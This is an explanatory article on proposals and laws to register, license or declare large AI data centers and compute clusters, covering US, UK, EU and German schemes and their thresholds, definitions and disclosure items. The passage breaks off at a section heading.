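# Registration and Licensing of Large AI Data Centers and Compute Clusters

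## What registering and licensing an AI data center mean

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators have proposed requiring the owner or operator of a very large one to report it to a government (registration) or to hold a permit to build or run it (licensing). Others want states to report such sites to each other under a treaty (declaration). Most of these schemes are still proposals. All are based on the premise that the most capable AI systems need computing equipment so expensive that only a few companies can assemble it, and so bulky that a government could keep track of it.

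### What the buildings contain

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. The chips sit close together in tall cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Air can't carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat. A typical site also has an electrical substation and rows of backup diesel generators.

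The largest site in Epoch AI's database is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Its IT power, the electricity its computing hardware can draw, is about 1,246 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second to Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI estimates each site's power from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Registration would, at a minimum, require the operator to report the actual figure, which it already knows.

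IT power excludes cooling and other overheads, which add another 20 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, at 824 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts it at 1.2 gigawatts because it counts everything on the campus. A rule with a threshold in megawatts has to specify whether the threshold refers to IT power or total power.

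### Facilities, clusters and the parties behind them

A facility is the physical site, including its buildings, power supply and cooling. A cluster is a set of AI chips on a common network that can work on one task. The two often don't match one to one, because a facility can hold several clusters and a cluster can span several facilities. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing describes one cluster of about 110,000 processors at the Memphis site and then a second of the same size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a cluster "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even when those chips are in many places.

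A law or treaty that requires data centers to register needs an aggregation rule, which is the provision that determines which buildings count as a single data center. Epoch AI groups buildings together if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network joins them. That definition suits a researcher counting megawatts, but a regulator worried about large training runs might care much more about the network than about the distance.

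A registration or licensing law also has to assign the duty to someone. The owner holds title to the site or the chips, the operator runs them, and the tenant rents them. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, SpaceXAI owns the chips and the AI developer Anthropic uses all of them under an agreement of May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The arrangement at Abilene is more complicated. According to the trade directory Baxtel's *OpenAI* page, Lancium owns the campus, and Crusoe built eight buildings there and leases them to the cloud provider Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Epoch AI, however, describes Oracle as the owner of the chips "rather than the facility operator." The two sources thus use "operator" differently for the same site, and a statute that puts a duty on "the operator" without defining the term would risk the same confusion.

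The tenant is often the party a regulator most wants to know about, because the tenant trains the model. The tenant is also the hardest party to identify from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it and in what shares, because the rental terms are often secret.

### Units of computing

The basic unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP counts the work in a job, while FLOP/s measures how much work a machine can do each second. The relation between them is like that between miles and miles per hour, and gives the size of a training run in one line:

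training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches. It stays below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Musk's company, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

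An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and it allows a comparison between sites with different chips. The 990 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers. The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second because it believes most leading training runs now use that format. (Specification sheets such as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page list figures twice as high again, on the assumption that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation.) The 16-bit and 8-bit methods give the same number of H100-equivalents only for chips that also double their speed at 8 bits, so a threshold in this unit needs a stated number format.

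Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. If every chip worked on one job, at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the site could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten days. In practice, operators divide such sites among customers and tasks. A site's capacity therefore limits what someone could train there in a given time, but it is weak evidence of what anyone is training.

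### Why regulators look at hardware at all

The standard case for overseeing computing hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argue that computing power, or "compute," is easier to govern than the other inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Their reasons are that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a concentrated supply chain produces it.

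Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one place, along with power lines and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 MW in 2023. It also notes that an operator could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had yet shown that this works for an AI supercomputer. Another limit it notes is that most large data centers house general-purpose machines, so a satellite image of a big building with chillers doesn't show whether anyone is running AI inside it.

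Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip running one customer's job is also unavailable for another's. Data and algorithms are not excludable once published, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. As an example, the paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

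An inspector can measure compute by counting chips, since each model of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Talent is harder to measure. Citation counts are about the best measure anyone has, and they favor older researchers and vary from field to field.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on very few firms. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of these chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues published their paper. They warn that such shares can change.

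Some of these properties are more useful than others for registering data centers. Regulators can set a capacity threshold only because compute is quantifiable, and they can catch operators who fail to register only because data centers are detectable. Excludability makes a license enforceable, because an authority with legal power over the operator can have the machines switched off. Concentration is less useful for registration and mainly supports tracking the chips themselves, though a regulator could also check a list of sites against the manufacturers' sales.

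*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still gives detectability, excludability and quantifiability as the rationale for the whole approach. The argument's weak point is progress in software. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) acknowledges that better algorithms and chips steadily lower the hardware needed for any given ability, so one that takes a giant facility this year may later need only an inconspicuous one. It responds that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best models will still come from a handful of companies with giant facilities. Watching the largest sites therefore makes sense if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else's defenses. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, oversight of large sites only delays the point at which a smaller site can produce it, and the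 length of the delay depends on how fast the software improves. Some specialized models never needed a large site. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

Heim and colleagues also say that the same tools could be used to infringe civil liberties or protect powerful incumbents, so they would exempt small-scale computing.

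### From registration to declaration

Registration is the least demanding form of regulation. The owner or operator must tell an authority that a facility exists and supply specified facts about it, such as its location and capacity, but doesn't need permission to build or run it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, imposed such a duty for large clusters. With a register, officials no longer have to rely on satellite images and press releases, they know whom to contact in an emergency, and they can penalize a company for failing to report or making false statements. Registration alone doesn't let them stop anyone from building, but the information can support other restrictions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry of chip production that would restrict nothing by itself, but whose data governments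 would use to spot suspicious patterns, deny export licenses and impose sanctions.

Sastry and colleagues point out that registering a data center's location and owner gives regulators limited information when most developers rent their chips. They discuss also requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report very large computing jobs. This would show regulators who is using the chips, but because it is only a reporting requirement, customers could run their jobs without waiting for approval.

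Under a license, the company must wait for approval before running the facility, and the authority can refuse or delay it. Most regulation outside AI imposes penalties after harm occurs. Heim and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms so large that no one could pay for them afterwards. That test is hard for a data center to meet, because the building is dangerous only through what people do in it.

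Much of a license's practical force would probably come from its conditions. A permit without conditions gives the authority little information about who will rent the chips two years later. Conditions can impose continuing duties on the operator, such as protecting the site against theft of models, screening customers, admitting inspectors or shutting down a job when officials order it. A register, by contrast, mainly gives officials someone to contact. If the authority finds a breach, it can suspend or withdraw the permit, and because an idle billion-dollar facility is ruinous for its owner, the threat alone may be enough to secure compliance.

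A regime can register data centers but require the developer, rather than the facility, to get authorization. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines a duty to report large data centers with a rule that only developers who accept oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems.

An international declaration gives other governments or a treaty body a statement about a country's data centers that they can check. A national regulator, however strict at home, has no authority over data centers abroad, and a country's rivals have little reason to trust what it says about its own. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure in the United States to build more. They think openness about compute could ease similar suspicion, though in certain cases it might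 intensify a race. A treaty could in principle rest on declarations by countries that license nothing, so international declaration is broader in scope than licensing but not necessarily stricter.

Some treaty proposals are very strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would require any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Declaration is only the groundwork for a ban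 in this proposal, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

People take six positions on these options. Some want a register that only officials can read, and others want a public one that covers power, water and ownership. Some would license the facility. Others would license the developer or the model instead of the facility, or track the chips from sale to sale. The most ambitious want states to declare their clusters under an international agreement. They disagree about four questions: at what capacity the duty should begin, whether anyone could find a facility that its operator didn't report, how much comparable declarations have achieved for chemical plants and nuclear material, and whether a list of sites would help people who want to attack them.

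## A confidential government register of large clusters

Under the mildest of these proposals, owners of large clusters would tell a government agency what they have, and the agency would keep the information confidential. The United States ran one survey of this kind in 2024 and proposed a permanent version, which never took effect. Legislation in the last stages of its passage through the UK Parliament would create a less detailed register for a different purpose.

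### Why tell only the government

The main benefit a register could give officials is advance notice. Under the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, so a cluster would have first appeared in a report three to six months before it opened. If its owner then spent 100 days training a model, officials would have had roughly six to nine months between learning of the cluster and the model being finished. That is long enough to find people to test the model, or to check whether the site could withstand an attempt to steal the model. Satellite images show construction just as early, but they don't show who has rented the chips.

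Governments also want to know how much computing power their own industry has. This was the Commerce Department's main justification for its rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were adding AI to products that the military buys. The department said it needed to know how many American companies were building the most capable models, planned to build them or had the hardware to do so, so that it could decide whether the government had to stimulate the models' development.

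This emphasis comes from the law the department was relying on, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information to judge whether American industry can support national defense. The department justified including safety on the same grounds, arguing that the military can't depend on models that behave unpredictably or that an enemy could disable.

A register would also help a government act quickly if it later decided, perhaps after a serious accident, that large clusters needed inspections or licenses. Without one, it would first have to find out who owned, ran and rented each cluster, and at a site like Abilene those are all different companies. An agency with a current register could write to all of them the same day.

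Companies would probably answer more fully if the register were secret, because a six-month plan for a cluster reveals chip orders, financing, and sometimes the likely date of the next model. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act. However, secrecy also prevents anyone outside the agency from checking whether the entries are accurate or whether officials use them.

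### Executive Order 14110 and the survey of January 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

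The order also required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. It set the initial threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The requirement applied whether the holder trained models or only rented the machines out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order. The answers are confidential, so it's hard to say how much the government learned from them. BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models, so it might have missed a company that owned a very large cluster and only rented it out, and it would have missed any developer BIS hadn't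 heard of.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have closed that gap by making companies come forward themselves. A company would have had to email BIS if it was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do so within six months. Training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have triggered the same duty. The procedure had these steps:

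1. The company sends a notice by April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15. A notice due on April 15 covers everything it plans up to October 15.
2. BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a corrected one.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can request an extension.
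5. Once the company has nothing more to report, it says so every quarter. After seven such statements in a row it can stop until it has new plans.

Companies that had completed the January survey would only have had to report changes since then.

The rule fits clusters less well than it fits models. BIS's follow-up questions had to address four topics, all concerning models: training activities, ownership and protection of the model, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The list doesn't include a cluster's location or computing power. BIS could still have asked about them, since the list was open-ended and the order required those facts, but a company reading the rule would not have known how much detail BIS would want.

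It was also unclear whether companies would have had to keep reporting on clusters they were already running. The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, but the rule's text applied to "coming into possession" of one. Read literally, the rule could have let a company that kept running an old cluster, and did nothing else reportable, send its seven statements and stop reporting after 21 months, even if the tenants had changed completely. BIS's introduction to the rule suggests otherwise, because it refers to quarterly reports for as long as a company meets the reporting requirements. A final version would have had to settle this.

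The reporting requirement covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, including universities and research centers. It also covered these organizations' foreign branches, so an American company's cluster abroad would have counted, but a foreign company's would not.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The lower figure is odd because BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, and it may have chosen a wide range to avoid revealing the results. It estimated that reporting would take all respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Even if the estimate was several times too low, the paperwork would have been trivial for a company with a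 cluster worth billions of dollars.

BIS accepted comments on the proposal until October 11, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The proposal went no further. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order a similar survey for as long as Congress keeps the act in force. The order lasted less than 15 months, which is a strong argument for establishing a register by statute.

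### The Senate's shorter list

A month before the revocation, Senator Mitt Romney introduced a bill with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, was mainly about reviewing models before release, but it would also have required anyone who owned a data center that met the order's threshold for computing speed to report the facility's location and the owner's name.

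The bill left out computing power, which the executive order had included. It also did not cover tenants or future plans, and it set no schedule for updates, though the Secretary of Commerce could have added deadlines. A new office in the department would have had a year to write the reporting procedures and decide how to protect sensitive information.

Ownership complicates even a list of two facts. The bill defined a data center as a set of machines in one place, which suggests that the owner of the chips should report. But it required people to report "facilities" they own, which sounds more like the building. Where ownership is split, as at Abilene, each company could have argued that another had to report.

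The bill set a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of noncompliance, which was severe for so little information. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, or about 12 percent of the roughly $3 billion that 100,000 H100s would cost at the 2025 price in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A company might accept that expense to hide something valuable, but it would be unlikely to do so to hide the address of a building that anyone can see from the road. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, two weeks after its introduction.

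### The United Kingdom's register for cybersecurity

British law doesn't yet require data centers to register with a security regulator, but it probably soon will. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has passed both houses of Parliament, which now have to agree on its final wording. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords are due to return to the bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the bill becomes law, ministers will still need to make further regulations before the data center provisions take effect.

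The bill is meant to keep services running, and it would apply whether or not a site does any AI work. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, gives the example of a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed and most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down with them. The UK has had no minimum standards for the security or resilience of data centers.

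The thresholds are accordingly low. As introduced, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) covers data centers that serve other organizations from 1 MW of "rated IT load" and those that serve only their owner from 10 MW. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records a minister telling the bill's committee that these thresholds would capture the sites whose disruption could do the most damage. At the density of Colossus 2, 1 MW supports about 1,200 H100-equivalents, roughly an eightieth of the American threshold. The list would therefore include every large AI site in the country and many ordinary server halls.

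The bill defines the load as the maximum power available for the computing equipment, while the policy paper describes it as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation. A new hall that is half empty could therefore be above the threshold under the bill's definition but below it under the paper's.

Some members of the House of Lords thought capacity alone was too crude a test. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes Baroness Kidron's proposal to let Ofcom, the communications regulator, add a data center of any size if an incident there would likely disrupt the economy or daily life.

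An operator above the threshold would have three months to give Ofcom its name, head office address, contact details and the names of its directors or partners, and seven days to report any change. The bill as introduced doesn't require operators to report a data center's location, capacity, chips or tenants, so an operator with 20 sites would supply the same information as an operator with one. Ministers could add items through regulations. The intelligence agencies' own data centers would be exempt, as would commercial services to the extent that they handle secret or top secret government material.

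Even this information would be new to the regulator. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), the opposition spokesman Ben Spencer pointed out that operators of other essential services have no equivalent duty. He said the difference reflects how little information the government has about data centers.

### What a fuller form might contain

None of these schemes came with a published form for an individual site. The table shows one for Larkfield, an invented data center with 150 MW of IT power. It assumes 1,200 racks, each with 72 chips and drawing 125 kW, which together use the full 150 MW. With the same computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, the site would be equivalent to about 180,000 H100s.

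| Fact | Entry for Larkfield | Use to officials | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rarely changes** | | | |
| Address | Two buildings on one industrial estate | Sending inspectors; matching the site to permits and satellite images | Low, since the buildings are in plain view |
| Owner | A property fund owns the buildings, a cloud company the chips | Knowing whom to contact or fine | Low for the buildings, higher for the chips |
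| Power connection | 200 MW, including cooling | Limiting how many chips the site could be running | Moderate, especially the layout of the substation |
| Chip count | 86,400 chips of one model | Calculating the largest possible training run; comparing with manufacturers' sales | Fairly high, since rivals could work out spending and capacity |
| **Changes often** | | | |
| Tenants | An AI developer (70 percent) and a cloud reseller (30 percent) | Finding out who might be training a large model | High, since rental terms are usually secret |
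| Workloads | One long training run, then service to customers | Early warning of a new model | Very high, since it reveals a release schedule |
| Expansion | Another 50 MW within six months | Forecasting national capacity; preparing inspections | High, since it could move share prices |

The facts that rarely change are useful mostly because officials can check them against each other. If Larkfield declared only 40,000 chips, its racks would need about 70 MW, and BIS or Ofcom could ask what the other 80 MW was for. The chip count is the least stable of the four. An owner can replace every chip after a few years and multiply the site's computing power without changing the power connection, so the form has to record the chip model as well as the number of chips.

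The facts in the lower half matter more for AI, and they go out of date quickly. At 40 percent utilization, the developer with 70 percent of Larkfield could pass 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. The American rule would have made a training run of that size reportable. If the developer signed its lease on July 20 and started the run at once, it would finish by mid-August, two months before the next quarterly notice. The rule's six-month look-ahead would cover the run only if the developer had already planned it by July 15. For tenants, the British requirement to report changes within seven days would work better than a quarterly schedule.

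The owner can't fill in the whole form alone. It knows who its tenants are and how much power they use, but it may not know what they are running. If a tenant is a cloud reseller, the owner may know even less about the reseller's customers. A full declaration would need a section for the tenant to complete. The American rule addressed this indirectly by requiring developers to report large training runs wherever they took place.

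S. 5616 would have required disclosure of only the address and the owner. The executive order would have added the amount of computing power, and the proposed rule would have added some of the expansion plans and the largest workloads. The British bill would give Ofcom the name and head office of the operator. None of these measures specifically required tenants' names, although BIS could have asked for them in its follow-up questions.

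### Whether a list without powers changes anything

A critic can fairly say that registration changes little, since it requires no permission. If BIS had received a notice about Larkfield and found the developer's plans alarming, the proposed rule would have let it ask questions and wait up to 30 days for the answers. The 23-day training run could have been over by then. BIS would have known more, but the rule gave it no authority to delay the run or attach conditions to it.

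The usual reply is that governments have other powers, which they can't use on a site they don't know about. The British bill is a good example. Its register would hold little information, but Ofcom could demand more from an operator, enter the premises, interview staff and impose daily fines. Ministers could also give binding directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. Given those powers, a register that provides a name and a telephone number may be enough to start with.

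Some legislators want to go further. The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) is an amendment from the MP Alex Sobel for emergencies in which an AI system running in a data center helps to compromise other important systems. It was not among the three amendments the Commons voted on in June 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Such powers would be of little use to a minister who didn't know which operator to call. In *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, Lee (2026) reports that Singapore's parliament passed a bill in October 2026 that will require licenses for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers.

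It is less clear how useful it is to have a list ready, since a government could wait and compile one when needed. The American experience suggests that a standing register would save about three months. BIS took 88 days to get from the executive order to a survey, and then had to wait for the answers, even though it had at most 15 companies to survey. Three months matters a lot if the worry is a training run that takes a few weeks, but not very much if the government expects to spend two years debating a licensing law anyway.

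The objection is strongest against a list like the one in S. 5616 on its own. Researchers can already find most large sites and often their owners, so two more official facts per site would add little. Information about tenants, workloads and plans would add much more, but it is also what companies most want to protect. A government that asks for it will have to explain how it intends to use it.

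## A public register of power, water and ownership

People who live near data centers mostly want a public register. They want to know how much water a site will draw, whether it will raise their electricity bills and which company is behind it, and they couldn't learn this from a confidential filing with the Commerce Department. These concerns, more than worry about what AI models might do, prompted most of the data center reporting bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026.

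### Who wants the information

Residents often learn about a project late because developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In a statement released by Representative McIver's office (2026), Bryan Dunning of the Center for Progressive Reform, a policy group, accuses the industry of using these agreements to hide data centers' effects on energy supply, water and health. He wants communities to have enough time to respond to proposals. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends that local governments refuse to sign. It cites Big Rapids Township in Michigan, whose trustees barred employees and elected officials from signing such agreements on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

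Utilities plan power plants and lines years ahead, so if a developer cancels a project, other customers may pay for equipment that nobody needs. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the US Department of Energy argued in a filing for continuously tracking whether each project opens, shrinks or is cancelled. That would make it easier to charge the cost of new generation to the companies responsible for it.

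Legislators have no measured national total for data centers' electricity use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) provides the main American estimate, which is modeled from shipments of computing equipment and the electricity each device should use. It projects that data centers will use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent of US electricity in 2030. A register would give the model a measured starting figure, but much of the uncertainty would remain because it concerns how many chips companies will buy.

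Both parties want better data. In June 2026, the House science committee voted 34–1 for a bill to standardize how the government studies data centers' energy and water use (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports such standards and argues that utilities and local leaders need better information to plan for growth (South Asian Herald, 2026). Another Republican, Chip Roy, wants the Energy Department to report to Congress every year on large sites that receive federal support or faster permits (Texas Scorecard, *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use*). The parties disagree more about whether reporting should be compulsory and how much the public should see.

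### The Data Center Oversight Act

The broadest of the public registers is in H.R. 10950, which Eugene Vindman, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced on October 29, 2026. It would require the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, to collect and publish "comprehensive information" about existing and proposed data centers. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, lists what operators would have to disclose:

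- who owns the site
- how much energy and water it uses
- any supply costs that utilities could pass on to other customers
- whether the owners signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials
- whether union workers helped to build it
- whether it is within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, national park or home

The last three items would be of little interest to a security agency. They are meant for people deciding whether to oppose a project. Including proposed sites matters a great deal to these people, because a water-use figure is much more useful before the county votes than after.

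A company that didn't report, or that filed incomplete or misleading information, would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Senator Romney's 2024 bill had the same maximum, but used it to enforce the reporting of only two facts. Under this proposal, an operator could be fined that much for an incomplete answer about water, so the agency would need to specify how to measure each item before it could fairly fine anyone.

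The bill, H.R. 10950, will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. A sponsor could reintroduce it in the new House, which Democrats will control.

A still newer bill, proposed by Representative Debbie Dingell in December 2026, would require disclosure as part of a permit application. According to Edwards (2026), in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, an applicant would state the site's expected energy and water use, the sources of both, its deals with utilities, the number of permanent jobs and its likely life span. A new federal office would have 30 days to publish the application and open it for comment.

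### Yearly reports to the Environmental Protection Agency

Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán have a narrower bill, H.R. 9183, which covers only AI data centers. It was introduced on June 8, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record of the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Ed Markey introduced the companion bill, S. 4727, a day later. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary for companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

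The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) defines an AI data center as a facility or group of facilities that runs equipment for training AI models or operating them at scale and has a maximum rated capacity or total peak load above 50 megawatts. It must stand on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites."

The aggregation rule is the weak part of this definition. The bill doesn't specify whether "otherwise connected" means by a shared substation, a private road or a fiber-optic cable. If a cable is enough, two 30 MW buildings in different states might count as one data center. If it isn't, a company could split a large cluster between towns and report neither half. The duty to report falls on whoever "operates" the data center, but Epoch AI and Baxtel already use that word differently for the campus at Abilene.

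Operators would report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on energy, water, local air and water pollution, electronic waste, noise and light. The energy data would include power from the grid, on-site generators and backup systems, as well as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The reports would not have to name a site's owner or tenants. The EPA would examine ownership and leasing arrangements in a separate one-year study, but the resulting report would cover the industry as a whole and would not list each site.

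If a company failed to report, the EPA would first ask it to correct the problem and could impose a penalty only after six months without a report. The penalty would depend on the size of the facilities and the length of the delay, but the bill gives no amounts. It also sets no deadline for the EPA to write the reporting requirements and, according to Broadband Breakfast, authorizes no extra money for the work. Both versions were still in committee in late 2026 and will lapse, along with H.R. 10950, if Congress doesn't act.

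### The federal energy survey

The EIA may not need a new law to require energy data from data centers. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked the agency for a mandatory survey and pointed out that a 1974 act already allows it to require data from major energy consumers. That month the EIA (2026) started three voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, in Washington state and in the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and planned to ask each for the energy use of at least one data center. The EIA told the senators in April that it would use the pilots to learn which questions produce good answers, and that it planned a mandatory survey afterwards.

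On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, starting in 2027 with data for 2026. The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. It did not specify in its Federal Register notice whether companies would have to answer, although in April it had planned to require them to. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office, so the United States does not yet have a mandatory national survey of data centers.

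The survey's definition of a facility is clearer than the EPA bill's. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the survey would cover a separate building or a clearly marked area for computing equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also count. An official can check a site plan for shared cooling pipes, but it is harder to check whether buildings are "otherwise connected," as the EPA bill puts it.

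Residents would learn little from this survey, however. The EIA would collect figures for each facility but publish only totals, under a 2018 law that protects confidential statistics. Someone in Memphis could find out how much electricity American data centers use in total, but could not get any figures for Colossus 2.

Congress has also approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large bill on energy permits that would make utilities report their electricity sales to data centers separately (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it by 249 votes to 176 on December 1, 2026, and sent it to President Trump (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). Utilities meter their customers' consumption and have no particular reason to understate it, so their figures would be a good check on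 what operators report. The figures would miss electricity that a site generates for itself.

### The European and German registers

The European Union already has a compulsory register. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centers whose installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, compared with thresholds of 1 megawatt in the proposed American survey and 50 megawatts in the EPA bill. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. Owners and operators first had to report in September 2024 and now report every year. Their reports include the site's name, owner, operator and municipality, its floor area and installed power, and its yearly energy use, water use, reuse of waste heat and data traffic.

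Germany went further with a national register under its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which set the threshold at 300 kilowatts. devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* notes that the act also has data center requirements beyond the European minimum. These included limits on how much electricity new sites could use for cooling and other overheads, so the authorities could use the figures for more than statistics.

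Many European operators missed the first reporting deadline. Outsiders can't easily tell which ones, because the public can see only totals and averages from the European database, a restriction that is in dispute. The directive also requires operators to publish information about each site themselves, except for trade secrets. A resident who finds nothing online can't tell whether the operator claimed that exception, ignored the requirement or fell below the reporting threshold.

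The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026), or H.R. 10005, is a bill that would set up a voluntary yearly survey of data centers' energy and water use. The Commerce Department would publish the results on an interactive map and name the data centers that didn't give complete information, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. Naming them probably works best on companies that need local approval for their next building, and it doesn't help with sites the government doesn't know about.

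### Trade secrets and cost

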